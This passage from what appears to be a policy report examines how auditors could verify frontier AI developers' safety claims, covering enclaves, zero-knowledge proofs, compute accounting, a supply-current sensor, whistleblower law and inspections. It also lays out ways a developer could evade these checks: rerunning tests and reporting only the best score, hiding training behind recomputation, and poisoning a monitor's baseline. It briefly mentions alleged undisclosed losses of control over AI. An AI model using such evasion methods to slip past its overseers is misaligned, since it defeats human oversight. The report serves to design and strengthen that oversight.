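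The pilot still required considerable trust in Google. The evaluators agreed to proceed without inspecting all the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary. Google also ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude. If the developer being audited is also the cloud provider, the auditor depends on that developer for part of the proof.

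Physical access is another weakness. Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its promised protection for H100 chips, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of the field by the consultancy noze. This exclusion matters little to a hospital that rents a chip in someone else's data centre, but a developer with its own data centre can remove a chip and tamper with it.

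Customers also usually can't confirm that they are getting the tested model. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two services through which businesses use leading models, offers attested answers through its ordinary interface.

### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that it did a calculation correctly on secret data, without revealing the data. The company commits to the model's weights, rewrites the model's arithmetic as a huge set of equations, and answers random challenges to show that it knows values satisfying all the equations. If it had used other weights or skipped part of the calculation, it would almost certainly fail the challenges. The auditor does not have to trust a chip maker, and can check the finished proof in seconds or less.

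Producing the proof is slow. One published system surveyed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a 2,048-token prompt correctly. At that rate, proving one-token answers to 200 multiple-choice questions of that length would take about 45 hours on one chip. The largest frontier models have more than a trillion parameters.

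The computation needed for such proofs may be falling quickly. In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable reported proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100. noze points out that Attestable calls these early results, limits the text to 16,000 tokens and has not named its proof system, so outsiders cannot yet assess how secure the proofs are.

Proving how a company trained a model is harder still, because training repeats the calculation millions of times. For one common kind of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation, proving a single step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids the repetition by proving only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picks. The researchers estimated the time for a 13-billion-parameter model at 131 seconds by adding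 up separate measurements of the operations on artificial data.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes a way to check a frontier-scale training run. The developer would commit to its training data, starting weights and model design, then publish hashes of intermediate results as it trained. The auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would rerun those steps and prove that the results matched. Because a developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for training that never took place, the auditor would also install devices that record the traffic between machines.

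They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Nobody has built the system, and they estimate that a working demonstration is about three years away. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, although both are increasingly important at the frontier.

Zero-knowledge proofs work only for claims that can be stated mathematically, such as "the model scored 64." A claim like "we took appropriate measures" can't be stated that way, so no advance in cryptography will make it provable by this method.

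### Accounting for the computers

A company sometimes also needs to prove that it is not doing something, for instance that it is not training a large model without its auditors' knowledge. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how compute accounting could support such a claim. The company declares and verifies everything its chips did, and the auditor compares the total with what the chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, the chips could not also have done a large secret training run.

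Suppose a developer's data centres can perform 10²⁷ operations a year and the developer accounts for 95% of them. The remaining 5 × 10²⁵ operations are too few for a hidden training run above California's threshold of 10²⁶, but enough for five runs at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The auditor therefore has to decide how large a hidden run would matter before deciding how much unexplained computing to tolerate.

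The declared figures are also hard to verify because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a company declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of this repetition. A dishonest company could use the same explanation to conceal another run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends rerunning some of the declared work and combining accounting with sensors outside the chips. Neither method would reveal a data centre that the company never mentioned.

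Kimpson (2026) tested one such sensor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A coil recorded the electric current flowing to a graphics chip for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, answering requests or training a model. Software learned to recognize the first two activities, which were treated as permitted, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson used five methods to disguise it.

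The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because an operator who secretly trains a model during it can teach the software to treat training as normal. The monitor may then miss hidden training. The method could help to confirm that a data centre only answers customers' requests, but all training was forbidden in the test, so the results do not show that the sensor could tell an undeclared training run from a declared one.

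### An example: did the company test the model before launch?

Suppose a company launches a model on 10 March and claims it had already given the model a 200-question test on handling pathogens. The model got 64 questions right, below the company's limit of 80. The following records would support the claim.

| Date | Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | An outside party receives the hash of the test plan, which contains the questions, the scoring rules and the limit of 80 | The company had fixed the plan by 2 March |
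| 4 March | The same party receives a signed statement from an enclave, with the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions | By 4 March, this test had run on the model with this hash and produced a score of 64 |
| 10 March | Customers start using the model | The test came before the launch |
| From 10 March | Enclaves on the company's servers attest to the hash of the model answering customers | Those servers run the model that took the test |

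The auditor opens the plan, recomputes its hash, and checks that the questions and code in the plan match those in the enclave's statement. If the model's hash is also the same on 4 March and after launch, the company could not have swapped the model, changed the limit or backdated the test, as long as the hardware is sound and the outside party is honest.

A mismatch could occur without cheating, because companies often compress a model before launch to make it cheaper to run, and compression changes the hash. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave do the compression and attest to it, which shows where the released model came from but not that it would score the same as the full version. In their tests, the compressed Llama got 51% on a general knowledge exam and the full version got 59%, a gap partly due to the compression. The auditor should therefore ask for the test to run on the compressed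 version. The hash of the weights also does not cover filters, instructions or tools that the company adds around the model.

None of these records would show that the test was any good. They would be strong evidence that the company ran the test, even if it was a poor one with all 200 questions taken from a textbook.

They also would not show whether the company left out unfavourable runs. Suppose the model's answers vary enough that it scores below the limit of 80 in only one run out of five. A company that runs the test five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one score below the limit, and with ten runs the chance is 89%. It can then send only the good result to the outside party, and every statement in the log will be true. According to research that Trask and colleagues cite, one frontier laboratory did something similar on a popular public leaderboard, where it tried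 27 private versions of a model and published the best score.

The plan can reduce this problem by fixing the number of runs in advance. Under the rules in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which concerns tests of AI research agents, every official run counts once it starts, even if it never finishes. The company could still rehearse on its own machines, so the auditor should write the questions and keep them secret until the official run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting tests, includes questions about whether the developer tested earlier versions without reporting the results and whether the tested version differs from the released one. A company can still lie in its answers, but making a false statement is legally riskier than keeping quiet.

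### Employees

An engineer who watched the first four runs fail knows about failures that no hash can reveal. California's SB 53 offers such people some protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, and that the employer may not retaliate if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the report. Violations include breaking the company's own framework, misleading people about it and failing to report a critical safety incident.

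When a reported danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief the board every quarter. The term "covered employees" is unclear and might include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team.

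LawAI also identifies several gaps:

- Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although companies often use them for safety tests.
- A report about a danger that breaks no law must concern a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so a risk of 49 deaths would probably not be enough.
- The law does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent.
- The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages.

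The first gap could have mattered at Anthropic, where the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. The contractors were among the people best placed to notice, but this law would not have protected them for reporting it, unless a court treated them as employees, as it might for some who worked long-term and full-time.

Critics blame changes that legislators made shortly before the bill passed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection and weakened the safeguards. Opponents had objected strongly to the earlier whistleblower provisions, according to letters in the legislature's files that the San Francisco Public Press obtained. The bill left a committee on 29 August 2025 with one weakening amendment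 and had dozens more additions and deletions by 5 September, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall many of the details.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticizes the law but credits it with requiring notices that tell employees their rights and a secure channel for raising concerns.

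The protection that matters most to adherence is not limited to covered employees, so "illusion" is too strong a word for it. Even a junior engineer who sees the company skip a test that its framework requires can report it. The limits on who is covered matter more when the framework itself is inadequate. An employee who believes that a threshold is dangerously high, and that the company is faithfully following it, has no violation to report, so they must qualify as covered and judge the danger to be catastrophic.

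### Incident reports, inspections and subpoenas

SB 53 gives the state few ways to find a violation that no employee reports. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state must now rely on media reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

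The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but they can report only what they notice, and OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack until the victim called. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to a copy of the bill on the law firm Sidley's website, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them and compare them with a company's public statements.

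Unannounced inspections give a company less time to prepare. Brundage and colleagues include them in their highest assurance level, along with bounties for whistleblowers who reveal a theft or computing power that the company has not accounted for.

Arms control provides some precedents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe how nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material, visit sites and take environmental samples. The accounts resemble compute accounting, and the samples can reveal activity that a country left out of its accounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows a country to demand a special inspection of another, but no country ever has. An unused right to inspect may still deter cheating, but it produces no evidence.

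Some officials can compel a developer to hand over documents instead of relying on what it chooses to share. The European Commission has this power, and California's attorney general can issue subpoenas. Compelled disclosure is especially useful for finding omissions, because investigators can request internal messages written by people who did not expect an outsider to read them. But investigators have to know what to ask for, and the company's lawyers still search the files. According to the attorney general, OpenAI answered a subpoena about the July attack largely with blog posts and other public information.

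Penalties for false statements can make people more careful about what they sign, though they don't expose false statements by themselves. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small for this purpose. A company that thought it had a 5% chance of being caught would face an expected fine of at most $50,000 for one false statement, and delaying a major launch by a week could cost far more. American executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false financial accounts, which gives them a more personal reason to ask their staff whether the numbers are right.

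### Which falsehoods each source would expose

| Source | A false claim it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment or log, with the hash held outside | "We set this limit before the test" | Entries that were false from the start, and events nobody entered |
| Test in an enclave | "The released model got this score", when another model did | Bad runs the company left out; physical attacks on the chip |
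| Zero-knowledge proof | "This answer came from our tested model", when a cheaper one produced it | Bad runs again, and anything nobody can put in mathematical terms |
| Compute accounting | "We have no other large model in training" | Undeclared data centres, and runs small enough to fit in the gap |
| Outsider's own record | "Our log contains every access" | Events that bypass both records |
| Whistleblower | "We followed our framework" | Breaches that no employee noticed or dared to report |
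| Incident report | "We have had no serious incidents", if the company told the state otherwise | Incidents the company missed or hid |
| Inspection or subpoena | "We have no records of earlier runs" | Whatever the investigators did not think to look for |

The technical methods are best at exposing changes and substitutions. The known lapses were mostly omissions, and people found them by other means. Hugging Face discovered the July attack, OpenAI allegedly told investigators about losses of control that it had not made public, and Anthropic found the gap in its own filters. Even a perfectly sealed log of the companies' ordinary safety tests would probably have revealed none of these.

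This comparison is a little unfair to the technical methods, because hardly any developer has used them in a way that could expose its own false claims. They may also be more useful once someone suspects a problem. An employee's tip about four failed runs is one person's word against the company's. But if an outsider holds a hash of the test log from that week, investigators can at least tell whether anyone has edited the log since.
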